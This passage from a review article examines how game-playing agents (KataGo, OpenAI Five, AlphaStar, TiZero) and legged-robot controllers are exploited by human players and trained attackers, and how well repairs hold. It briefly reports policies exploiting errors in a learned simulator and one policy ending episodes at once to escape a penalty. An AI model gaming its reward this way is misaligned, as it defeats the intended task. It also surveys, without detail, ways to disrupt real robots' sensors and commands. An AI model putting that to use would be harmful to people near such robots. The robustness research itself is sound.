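| KataGo, December 2023 | Same-shape ring attacker | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
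| KataGo, May 2024 | Large-ring attacker | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Bamboo-joint attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker that passes first | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

Successful attacks also required more compute. The original attacker took 2,223 V100 days to train. The ninth attacker, which built on it, took 7,337 V100 days in total and still won less often at 4,096 visits.

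There are two reasons for caution. First, with little search, the repaired program was no harder to attack than the old one. After about 500 days, the bamboo-joint attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, a rate the original attacker took longer to reach against the unrepaired KataGo. Second, a stalled attack can suddenly improve. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred days before it found a strategy that worked against much more search, so the 4% and 5% in the table could be temporary. The ninth attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits despite never training against more than 512.

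### KataGo in 2026 and the match with Shin Jin-seo

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing a larger and stronger type of network that month, but the team did not test it because they would have had to change their software. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a ring attack would work on KataGo in 2026.

In July 2026 KataGo lost a match to Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, by two games to one. Shin started each game with two extra stones on the board. He had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, describes Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

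Shin lost the first game badly after an early move he had not expected, according to 강's *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'* (2026). A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), explains that in the second game he wanted to protect the lead that the extra stones gave him, so he opened with the flying dagger, which settles a large part of the board early and leaves less room for a comeback. KataGo recovered ground in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was going to lose, but he won by 4.5 points. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the third game, which he won by 11.5 points, as a contest for territory without much fighting.

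The flying dagger is the only link to a known weakness, and the connection is tenuous. KataGo's developers had already corrected that problem, and the opening was reportedly chosen to shrink the board, not to make KataGo misplay it. None of these reports mentions a ring, a gift or an early pass. The scores also look like ordinary strong play. The two stones were worth about 17 or 18 points, and KataGo made up only part of that deficit in each of its two losses to Shin. With the ring attack, by contrast, Pelrine had won even after giving a program nine stones.

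## Video-game agents facing inventive human players

Most of the attackers that beat KataGo were programs, but in April 2019 OpenAI gave the public four days to beat its agent for Dota 2, a team battle game. It counted both failed and successful attempts. Dota 2 and the war game StarCraft II both run in real time and hide much of the map from each player. The agents that OpenAI and DeepMind built for them between 2017 and 2019 are old, but their games against people are unusually well documented.

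### The 2017 one-on-one bot

In Dota 2, each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and earns gold to buy items. Waves of computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base along three lanes defended by towers. The full game has five players on each team, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base. In the one-on-one version, a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower.

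OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot played only one-on-one and learned mainly by self-play. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot beat the top one-on-one player, Sumail, 6–0 and the former world champion Dendi 2–0 during the week of The International, the game's world championship. Earlier that week, a professional, Pajkatt, won one game of three by buying a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was normally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with an early wand because OpenAI had limited its bots to a few dozen approved sets of items.

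The wand resembles an unlisted bet in poker. Someone could have identified the early wand as a risk by comparing the approved sets with the items on sale, but predicting how much damage it would do would have been harder. OpenAI fixed the weakness by adding the wand to the approved sets.

At an event during the championship, players fought the bot in over 1,000 games using any strategy they liked, and OpenAI describes three kinds of exploit that worked. Some players lured each wave of the bot's creeps away as soon as it appeared, until dozens were chasing them and the bot's tower slowly fell. Others bought an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made them fast enough to kill the bot early, then used that lead to kill it again. A few very skilled players killed it at the start by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

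Comparing item lists might also have revealed the speed trick. Luring creeps, though, needs no unusual item, and copies of the bot had presumably never tried it on each other. The quick spells are closer to good play than to an exploit. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the bot. One player tried to distract it by rushing it with a courier, the unit that carries items, and failed. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 1,000 games people won. It thought it could fix these weaknesses the way it had fixed the wand, but it moved on to the five-a-side game instead.

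### Restrictions and randomised training

OpenAI Five learned a reduced version of the five-a-side game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agent supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes and that items letting a player control several units at once were left out. Hand-written scripts decided which items its heroes bought and how it used its courier. Its human opponents played under the same restrictions, so they could beat it only with moves that its simulator allowed, and its results don't show how it would have coped with the other 100 heroes.

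The developers randomised the training games to prepare the agent for unusual opponents, a method they had learned from the one-on-one project. According to OpenAI (2018), that project's first agent beat scripted bots in March 2017 but became confused against people. It began to beat people after the developers randomly varied the units' health, speed and starting level during training. When a test player later kept beating the one-on-one bot, they increased the variation, and he started to lose.

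For OpenAI Five, the developers also varied the heroes on each team and the items they bought. The agent always bought the same items for a given hero in real matches, but in training the developers added, removed or swapped some of them so that it would face opponents with other equipment. This extends the wand repair from one purchase to many. Other variations helped the agent discover useful tactics. Early in training, for example, a powerful monster called Roshan killed any hero that came near, and the agent might have learned to avoid it for good. The developers therefore set Roshan's health anywhere between zero and the full amount, so that the agent could sometimes win even early in training.

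There is little direct evidence that randomisation protected the agent from exploits. The test player's losses suggest that it did, but they are an anecdote about one person. Berner and colleagues ran a controlled test of only one of these variations, assigning heroes to random lanes, and found little benefit. That test also measured skill against other agents early in training, not resistance to inventive people.

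OpenAI Five lost both its matches against professionals at The International in August 2018, soon after OpenAI dropped a simplification that allowed multiple couriers. OpenAI's *The International 2018 results* rejects that change as the explanation for the losses and calls for more training and bug fixes. Earlier results support OpenAI's view, since the agent had already lost two of three games to the professional Team Secret while the simplification was in place. From October 2018 to April 2019, it won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams, including two against OG, the world champions. OG had chosen an unorthodox line-up to exploit the agent's perceived weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*.

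### Forty-two losses in 7,257 public games

OpenAI (2019) said it opened OpenAI Five to the public to find out how far people could exploit it. Between April 18 and 21, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against the agent. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them, which gave the agent a win rate of 99.4%. That rate counts abandoned games as wins for the agent, and people abandoned 3,140 games, some before the main game had started. Human teams won 1.0% of the 4,117 games they played to the end. The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, and the teams that won at least once won only 24% of their games.

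ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how one team won ten games in a row. The players spread out across the lanes and refused to fight the agent's heroes as a group. They killed creeps before the creeps could reach their base, which made their buildings much harder to destroy. They used invisibility to attack buildings and escape. Once the agent's Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly with items chosen for damaging buildings, and the agent was slow to defend it. The agent's learning was switched off during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a plan that worked once could work again.

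Luck is a poor explanation for this streak, although with so many teams playing, some would have won by luck. Even if each of the 29 winning teams had an even chance in every game, the probability that at least one of them would win ten particular games in a row would be only about 3%.

The tactics also fit Berner and colleagues' description of the agent's habits. It relied heavily on large group battles, and early in training it fell far behind when opponents avoided them. This was likely because its training partners were copies of itself and usually joined the battle. Invisibility was another plausible weakness, because OpenAI's matches in June 2018 had excluded it. In a blog post before the public games, Irpan (2019) correctly predicted that somebody would find an unconventional strategy that the agent handled badly, but did not specify the strategy.

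Greg Brockman of OpenAI concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. That seems fair, although players had little time to search. Even if every public game had lasted 45 minutes, the games would total about 227 days, compared with 45,000 years of self-play. People learn far more from each game than a training program does, but the attackers that beat KataGo and those that beat the simulated runners had many more attempts.

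An agent's record against people is a poor measure of its exploitability. OpenAI Five lost 0.6% of its games to the public, but it lost over 98% of its games to a second agent, Rerun, which OpenAI trained for two months with the final version of the training system. Rerun probably won by playing better, not by exploiting a blind spot. Still, a best response to OpenAI Five would win at least as often as Rerun did, so OpenAI Five was close to as exploitable as an agent can be.

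### AlphaStar's loss to Grzegorz Komincz

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy their opponent. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that its agent beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. In those games, the agent received data about all visible units across the map at once, while a person has to move a camera to see them. In January 2019, Komincz won a live game against a prototype that also had to move a camera.

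Komincz scouted carefully and built an army of Immortals that overpowered AlphaStar's mass of Stalkers, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report and discussion on a StarCraft forum. He also kept raiding AlphaStar's base with a warp prism, a flying transport. AlphaStar repeatedly pulled its army back to defend, which kept it from attacking while Komincz built up his forces. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* calls this a blatant failure to manage its units sensibly.

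Spectators disagreed about whether the camera or the raids decided the game. The camera version was a prototype that had trained for only seven days, but DeepMind's internal ratings put it almost level with the version that saw everything. This makes the camera a less likely explanation, although the ratings came from games against other agents, which may not have raided as Komincz did. Komincz had also played five games against AlphaStar by then, so he may have had a better idea of what to expect, as one participant in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* pointed out, and one game isn't enough to tell which of these causes was responsible.

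### Training agents to find weaknesses

DeepMind's answer to inventive opponents was league training, in which some agents exist only to expose the weaknesses of others. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three types of agent:

- Main agents are the ones DeepMind wants to improve. They play themselves and frozen copies of every type of agent, and they meet an old opponent more often if it beats them more often. An opponent that wins 60% of its games comes up three times as often as one that wins 20%.
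- Main exploiters play only against the current main agents and look for ways to beat them.
- League exploiters play frozen copies from the whole league and look for weaknesses that its members share.

The program periodically resets the exploiters to an agent that imitates human games, so they don't all settle on the same attack. The full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, and produced almost 900 frozen players in 44 days.

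Vinyals and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, on one map and with one of the game's three races, to test what the exploiters contributed. Elo rates playing strength. Relative population performance measures exploitability by comparing whole leagues, and higher figures are better.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
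| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

A difference of 284 Elo points corresponds to winning about 84% of games, so the exploiters seem to have made the main agents much stronger as well as harder to exploit. However, the measure of exploitability describes the whole league, and a person faces only one agent from it.

Another test compared ways of choosing training opponents. An agent trained by plain self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, close to the 1,540 reached by mixing self-play with older opponents. But its win rate against the earlier version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. An agent can therefore keep a high rating while forgetting how to beat strategies it once handled.

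In the full league, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, even though they kept adapting to the latest main agents. This is better evidence of robustness than beating old attacks, but it covers only weaknesses these exploiters could find in the time they had. Human games also mattered a great deal. Without any human data, the agent's Elo in the smaller experiment was 149. The league began with strategies that people use, so its success doesn't show that exploiters would discover those strategies by themselves.

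The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's public ladder. They played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues say the test did not directly measure how well the agents would withstand repeated attempts to exploit them.

### Searching for TiZero's mistakes in football

A program can also look for an agent's weaknesses by changing the situation instead of training an opponent. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a method, MADRID, and applies it to TiZero, an agent that plays simulated 11-a-side football. After 45 days of training, TiZero outperformed earlier learned agents by a large margin.

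MADRID looks for starting positions in which some other policy would do better than TiZero. It uses 51 of these reference policies, consisting of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three scripted bots. It estimates TiZero's regret, meaning how much worse TiZero does than the reference policy, as

regret = V(reference policy, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

where V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores, and 0 if neither scores within 128 steps. If a reference policy scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero can't score against itself, the regret is 1. The search works as follows.

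1. It divides the pitch into 160 cells and sets up one storage slot for each pair of ball location and reference policy, 8,160 in all. It puts random starting positions in some of them.
2. It picks a stored position and shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. It plays out the new position four times and averages the regret.
4. It stores the new position if its slot is empty or holds one with lower regret.

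Keeping a separate slot for each part of the pitch stops the search from returning thousands of versions of a single mistake.

TiZero often passed to players who were clearly offside. A player is offside if he is in the opponents' half and closer to their goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent, and his team loses the ball if a teammate passes to him. Where TiZero made these passes, the reference policies ran towards goal themselves and scored. The simulator enforces the offside rule, but TiZero had learned to play well without learning to apply it reliably. In other positions, TiZero shot into its own goal.

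The reference policies scored against TiZero in about 70% of the positions that MADRID found. In purely random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies (the average regret was just below zero), so unfamiliar positions alone did little harm. The 70% may be somewhat inflated, because a search that keeps the highest of many four-game averages will also keep some lucky results.

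A real opponent can't place TiZero's players on the pitch, and Samvelyan and colleagues did not test whether an opponent could steer a match into these positions. One weakness doesn't depend on these positions, which is that TiZero's players always sprint and defend by blocking opponents instead of tackling them. In one example, an attacker walked slowly past three defenders and scored. Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining on the positions to future work, so it is unknown whether another search would find weaknesses in a retrained TiZero.

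### Counting the attempts that failed

Reports of human exploits are a selected sample. A player who beats a famous agent with a strange trick has a story to publish, while one who tries five strange tricks and loses usually doesn't. The 2017 Dota 2 bot's weaknesses are well known, but without the number of games people won, we can't tell whether its exploits worked often or only occasionally. Complete records give a more balanced picture:

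| Agent | Games against people | Games the agent didn't win |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, public games, 2019 | 7,257 | 42 (0.6%) |
| AlphaStar, games against two professionals, 2018–19 | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| AlphaStar, final version on the public ladder, 2019 | 90 | 29 (32%) |
| Generals.io agent, public ladder, 2026 | 1,147 | 201 (18%) |

These records count all losses, not just those to exploits, and the opponents differed greatly in skill. The most recent record is in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026). Generals.io is a simpler war game in which players also can't see most of the map. The agent trained only against its current self, with no league and no human data, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings over two months. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first of them had 256 games in which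 to find a reliable exploit but won only 26% of them.

An agent can also have a strong overall record despite a serious weakness, because most opponents play only a few games. OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate includes its losses to a team that beat it ten times in a row. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in competitive Pokémon. Its agent could beat a professional when both sides used the single team it had trained on, but strong players adapted and beat it after enough games in a row. Attackers trained against the paper's agents won almost every game.

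Human players have also found simple tactics that repeatedly beat agents. The fighting-game agents in *Reinforcement Learning* could defend themselves when a person attacked, but lost fairly consistently to people who stayed on the defensive and timed low kicks well. The paper does not report how many other tactics people tried.

Results from matches between agents can be just as misleading, as they were in poker. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents for Legends of Code and Magic, a digital card game. Two agents that were closely matched in direct play differed by 28 percentage points when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The researchers trained only one such opponent per agent, so some of that gap could be chance.

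## Legged robots pushed and misled within realistic limits

Although a walking robot seldom has an opponent as a Go program does, people can push it, its sensors can give false readings, and its operator can send it bad commands. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained attackers to cause all three problems for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing roughly 50 kg. They kept each disturbance within the range a robot might meet in ordinary work and repeated one of the attacks on a real robot.

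### How a robot learns to walk in simulation

A walking controller is a policy that reads the robot's sensors many times a second and outputs a target angle for each joint. Its basic inputs are the angle and speed of every joint, the direction of gravity, the body's speed, and the speed and turning rate the operator requests. More advanced controllers also receive a height map of the nearby ground. Training on real robots would be slow and damage them, so engineers run many simulated copies in parallel. The controller earns reward mainly for moving at the requested speed, and a fall ends the attempt.

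No simulator exactly reproduces a real floor's friction or a real sensor's noise. Domain randomisation compensates by varying the simulated conditions, so one robot may walk on ice with a faulty tilt sensor while another gets a shove on firm ground. A controller that does well across all these variations is more likely to cope with the real world.

The controller gets no practice with conditions outside the ranges its engineers chose. It may also get too little practice with dangerous combinations inside those ranges, because training raises the average reward, and a very rare sequence that makes the robot fall barely affects that average. Suppose a robot falls only if seven pushes in a row each come from a specific quarter of the compass. Random pushes will produce that sequence, on average, once in 4^7, or 16,384, attempts. An attacker that can watch the robot and learn from its stumbles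 can search for the sequence instead of relying on chance.

### Leaving out one direction

Shi and colleagues first attacked a deliberately simple controller that had no map of the ground and had not been trained with random pushes. The simulated robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The attacker could push its body with a force of up to 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg object, along each horizontal axis. The experiment had three stages.

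1. The attacker could push sideways in one direction only. It learned to make the robot fall.
2. The researchers trained the controller further against that attacker.
3. They trained a new attacker that could push to either side. It made the robot fall again, mainly by pushing in the direction that the first attacker couldn't use.

Anyone who knew which pushes the retraining included could have predicted the weak side before the search for a new attack began, but not the timing or force an attack would need. The original controller's training had included no pushes from either side, so the experiment shows that retraining against pushes from one side did not protect the robot from pushes from the other. It doesn't show that a gap in the original simulator caused the weakness.

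A second experiment in the same study comes closer to showing that. This time Shi and colleagues used domain randomisation from the start but left out sideways pushes by keeping every random push within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight behind. They then measured the smallest steady push that would topple the robot from each direction and found, as expected, that the robot was weak against pushes from the side. A learned attacker pushed from one side. Retraining strengthened the robot there, but the other side stayed weak until a second attacker found it and the controller was retrained again. The steady-push test had already exposed the weakness, so an engineer could have confirmed this prediction without training an attacker.

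ANYmal's left and right sides are close to mirror images, so a good response to a push from the left should also work, when mirrored, for a push from the right. The network did not learn this symmetry by itself, but engineers can build it in. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) penalised their controller whenever its response to a mirrored situation differed from the mirror image of its original response. They wanted to make the robot walk more naturally, and did not test whether a repair on one side carried over to the other.

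The more obvious remedy is to train with pushes from more directions. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) trained with pushes from six. Across a range of disturbances, their simulated robot survived 77% on average, while a conventional controller survived 50%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the six directions, because the conventional controller wasn't trained at all.

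### Random pushes that caused no falls

Robotics researchers already had standard push tests, and Shi and colleagues ran four of them on the simple controller, within the same limits as the first attacker:

- one constant push of random strength and direction
- a new random push every two seconds
- a push of maximum strength in a new random direction every two seconds
- a single random shove lasting 0.2 seconds

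None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned attacker always succeeded. An engineer relying on these tests would have concluded that the robot was safe against pushes of this size.

The comparison slightly favours the attacker, which could change its push every time the controller acted, while the random tests changed theirs once every two seconds at most. Some of the attacker's advantage may therefore come from speed. In another experiment, with a smaller difference in speed, Shi and colleagues trained a controller under random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, and a learned attacker with the same 100-newton limit still made it fall. Domain randomisation did help, since this controller withstood stronger attacks than one trained without it, but further training against learned attacks helped more.

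Zhang and colleagues made the cleanest comparison between random disturbances and a learned attacker. They tested both on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, and gave them the same powers and limits. Both could falsify sensor readings, alter the controller's outputs and change motor strength. The table shows how often the simulated robot completed its task.

| How the controller trained | Random disturbances | Learned attack |
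|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The last two controllers perform almost equally under random disturbances, but the learned attacker defeated one of them every time and the other rarely. However, Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker and the controller in alternation and don't report training a new attacker against the finished controller, so the 95.7% may partly reflect the controller's training against a familiar attacker.

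The attacker received a small penalty for every moment it interfered, so it learned to interfere selectively. In one example, it did nothing while the robot walked on flat ground, then interfered briefly as the robot prepared to climb a stair, and the robot fell. The simulated runner in You Shall Not Pass had similar critical moments.

### Three degrees of false tilt

Shi and colleagues' harder target was the controller that ANYmal robots used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence research agency's competition in which robots explored tunnels and caves. CERBERUS, the team using it, won. The controller was trained with domain randomisation, had a map of the ground, and rarely failed in the field.

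The attacker could change the following inputs and forces:

| What the attacker could change | Limit in either direction |
|---|---|
| Requested speed, forwards and sideways | 0.5 m/s |
| Requested turning rate | 0.5 radians (29°) per second |
| The controller's reading of the body's orientation | 3° |
| Force on the feet | 15 newtons |

Each of these could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds, so a false orientation reading needed a fifth of a second to grow from zero to 3 degrees. An error of 3 degrees is realistic. When the researchers compared the robot's orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements on a flat indoor floor, the estimate was sometimes off by almost that much, and such errors tend to be larger on slippery or uneven ground.

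False orientation readings, hostile commands, and forces on the feet never made the robot fall on their own, but any two of them together did. An engineer who checked each assumption separately would have found nothing wrong, so the failure is hard to predict from a list of assumptions.

The researchers could not reproduce exact forces on a physical robot, so they tested it using only false readings and hostile commands. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the attack made the robot fall on flat ground in both simulation and reality, although an automatic stop cut in before the real robot could hit the floor. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed on its feet in both. This agreement suggests that the attack exploited a real weakness in the controller rather than a flaw in the simulated physics. The 2-degree result is less informative because it came from shrinking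 an existing attack, and an attacker trained for the smaller limit might have succeeded.

The attacker's success depended heavily on how the researchers scored it. Their attacker lost a point for every step the robot stayed up and gained smaller rewards for tilting it, shaking it and straining its motors. They also tried the usual zero-sum scoring, in which the attacker's reward is the opposite of the controller's, but that attacker never made the robot fall. A fall ended the episode and stopped the controller's penalties for walking badly, so the attacker scored higher by keeping the robot upright and making it walk poorly. A failed attack may therefore reflect the attacker's scoring more than the robot's robustness. The researchers also had to penalise abrupt changes, because without this penalty the attacker flipped its false readings from one extreme to the other in a way that real sensors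 don't.

Controllers that weren't trained in a simulator can also have such weaknesses. Shi and colleagues' method also worked, in simulation, against a conventional controller for a smaller robot, the Unitree A1. That controller has no trained network and plans its steps by solving equations of motion, but it still makes assumptions because it relies on a model of the robot and on the robot's orientation readings.

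### One hundred volunteers with joysticks

Shi and colleagues recruited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to find out whether people could discover these weaknesses by hand. Each volunteer learned the controls and then had five minutes to use joysticks to topple a simulated robot run by the simple controller. They could push its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis and override its sideways speed and turning rate. Three volunteers toppled the robot.

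For a fair comparison, the researchers trained an attacker that couldn't see the robot's joint readings and could change its inputs only five times a second.

| | Average time before the robot fell | Average speed at which it rolled over |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful volunteer | 4.0 s | 1.77 rad/s |
| Second volunteer | 5.8 s | 1.53 rad/s |
| Third volunteer | 11.5 s | 2.80 rad/s |
| Learned attacker | 1.38 s | 5.04 rad/s |

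The volunteers spent just over eight hours on the task in total, far less practice than the attacker had in simulation. Nobody showed them the learned attack, although its pushes have to change several times within a second and a half, which would make it much harder to copy by hand than the ring attack on KataGo. The experiment is still a reasonable guide to what a hostile but untrained bystander could do, but it overstates the danger to better robots because this controller was never trained against pushes.

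### A repair that survived a new attack

The researchers repaired the DARPA controller by training it further in simulation, with a 5% chance that the learned attacker would replace the usual random disturbances. The attacker could use all three kinds of disturbance. The researchers kept the chance low because too many attacks can make a controller overcautious.

They then trained a new attacker against the repaired controller and raised the limit on orientation errors to 5 degrees. The attacker failed in simulation, and the real robot also stayed upright, even while an operator was disturbing it. The repair had only small drawbacks. Across the four terrains tested, average joint torque rose by at most 0.42 newton-metres, and on rough ground it fell by 1.76. The average error in following the requested speed grew by no more than 0.008 metres per second. The real robot also performed better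 on a wet, slippery whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller had quickly lost its balance.

The most likely reason this repair held, when repeated repairs to KataGo failed, is that the robot's attacker had much less freedom. It could change only a few quantities by small amounts, whereas a Go attacker can choose any legal move for hundreds of turns. There may well be a controller similar to the original that withstands every sequence of changes the robot's attacker is allowed to make.

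The search may also have missed some weaknesses. Each attacker Shi and colleagues trained settled on a single strategy, and they don't guarantee that their method finds every weakness. They could get different failures by changing the attacker's scoring. One attacker made the original controller knock the robot's body against its own front leg, and another overloaded a knee motor. They don't report retraining those attackers after the repair.

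They also did not attack the controller's map of the ground, although it supplies 208 of the controller's inputs and they expected it to be vulnerable too. An attacker could also use the terrain. In simulation, one attacker turned the robot towards the edge of some stairs before making it fall. *PROOF* (2026) addresses a related problem in robots that see with a depth camera, whose controllers can be misled directly by false images. Its four-legged robot learns to walk by the feel of its own body when its vision becomes unreliable. That should help when the camera fails badly, but a learned attacker would look for false images subtle enough that the robot keeps relying on them.

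### Who could do this to a real robot

A person could plausibly cause each of the three disturbances. Anyone who takes over a robot's radio link can send it commands, and *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, suggests that they could time an attack by watching the robot's stride in its video feed. Another survey, *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025), reports that attackers can disturb a motion sensor by playing a tone at the resonant frequency of its tiny moving parts. Researchers have already destabilised drones this way, and *SoK* (2025), a review of humanoid security, warns that similar sensor errors could make a humanoid fall.

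Pushing a robot requires no equipment. *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* (Ameesha S, 2026) describes a viral 2026 video that appeared to show a humanoid kicking a man who had just pushed it. It reports that some viewers suspected someone was controlling the robot remotely.

Copying Shi and colleagues' attack would be much harder than just making a sensor give a wrong reading, because the reading would have to be wrong by a chosen amount at a chosen moment. Their attacker received everything the controller did, including the phase of the robot's gait, and updated its disturbances 50 times a second. Anyone with that much access to a robot could probably do something worse by simpler means, such as walking it off a ledge.

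The attack is therefore more useful for finding the worst accident than for predicting what criminals will do. A slippery floor can produce a 3-degree error, and a careless operator can send a bad command at the same moment. Shi and colleagues call the risk of this happening during normal operation non-negligible but don't estimate it. The controller's record underground suggests the risk is small.

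### A learned simulator whose training data contained no falls

Some robots now train in a learned simulator, which replaces hand-written physics with a neural network that predicts what the robot's body will do next. Such a simulator has the same gaps as the recordings it was trained on. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator built for the ANYmal D. The recording released with it contains 10,000 rows of data covering 200 seconds of walking, during which the robot never falls.

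Singh trained new simulators on this recording, trained walking policies inside them, and then ran the policies in a conventional physics simulator. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 attempts inside the learned simulators, but in all 80 attempts in the physics simulator. Without any opponent, the policies had drifted into movements where the learned simulators' errors helped them.

The lack of falls in the recording explains why these simulators seldom predicted one, but it doesn't fully explain why the policies walked so badly. The original model released by the developers, which had learned from other data, also failed to predict any of the eight falls Singh tested it on, yet policies trained in it fell in only 10% of attempts in a first test and 37% in a later one. The recording also lacked most of the commands that the policies practised. It covered about twenty combinations of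 speed and turning rate, and only 12.8% of the practised commands were close to any of them.

Singh generated 6 million steps of movement, some of it noisy or random, and trained a new simulator on them, but the additional data did not solve the problem. One policy trained in that simulator learned to end each attempt immediately, because a penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed any reward it could get by walking. Singh attributes part of this failure to mistakes in the design of the new simulators.

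A simulator's prediction accuracy was a poor guide to whether it was safe to train in. Singh briefly retrained 18 copies of the original model on data from the physics simulator. All 18 then predicted the robot's movements better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk properly. A better way to rank the simulators was to run a policy already known to walk in each one and check how well it still followed commands. Singh ran all of these tests in simulation. Even the best policies fell often because they were trained only briefly.

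### Humanoids on stairs and in the boxing ring

Zhang and colleagues tested their two best humanoid controllers outside simulation, with 20 attempts per controller on each of five kinds of ground. The controller trained with domain randomisation completed 64 of 100 attempts, and the one trained against learned attacks completed 90.

| Ground | Domain randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
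| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

They also had the robot perform a 48-second dance. The controller trained with domain randomisation lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the other controller finished. Nobody attacked the robot in these tests, so they don't measure its resistance to a hostile person. But they show that practice against an artificial attacker can prepare a robot for ordinary hazards, which is some evidence that the attacks resembled real problems.

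In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the controller could not directly observe the forces pushing it. *ADAPT* (2026) tries to address this by giving the G1 an estimate of outside forces. In simulation, the estimate closely followed the applied forces. On the real robot, it showed when a disturbance began and roughly how strong it was relative to others.

*RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a G1 humanoid to box, using about 30 minutes of motion capture from professional boxers and a form of self-play in which each boxer faces a mixture of its opponent's past strategies. Three months later, *X-Box* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reported that its system beat RoboStriker in 97.6% of 16,384 simulated bouts. In 91% of all bouts, X-Box won because RoboStriker fell over.

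This resembles the fallen blocker's victories over the simulated runner, but the evidence is weaker. RoboStriker was trained for a single type of robot and most of the bouts put it in other bodies, although it also lost every bout in which both sides used the G1. Liu and colleagues don't report how often RoboStriker falls when its opponent does nothing, and it was this comparison that showed the runner wasn't simply clumsy. X-Box also wasn't trained specifically to beat RoboStriker, and it has a separate controller that keeps the robot balanced whatever its strategy. When the researchers matched X-Box against a rival with the same balance controller, only about 7% of bouts ended in a fall and X-Box's share of wins dropped to 64%.

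No robot fell in 18 bouts between real robots, which did not include RoboStriker. The robots fought less than they had in simulation. An A3 robot running X-Box spent 43% of its time punching in simulation but 30% in reality, and a G1's share dropped from 45% to 22%. Position data was always available in simulation, but in the real ring the tracking sometimes lost the robots, and a safety rule made them stand idle whenever that happened.

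The physical bouts also relied on each robot to report its fist positions honestly. Each robot calculated where its own fists were and sent the positions to the other robot, which used them to decide when to punch or dodge. Liu and colleagues' robots always sent the positions they had calculated, but an opponent could gain an advantage by sending false ones, without punching any better. An opponent that sent nothing might leave the other robot unable to defend itself.

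## Self-driving systems and hostile road users

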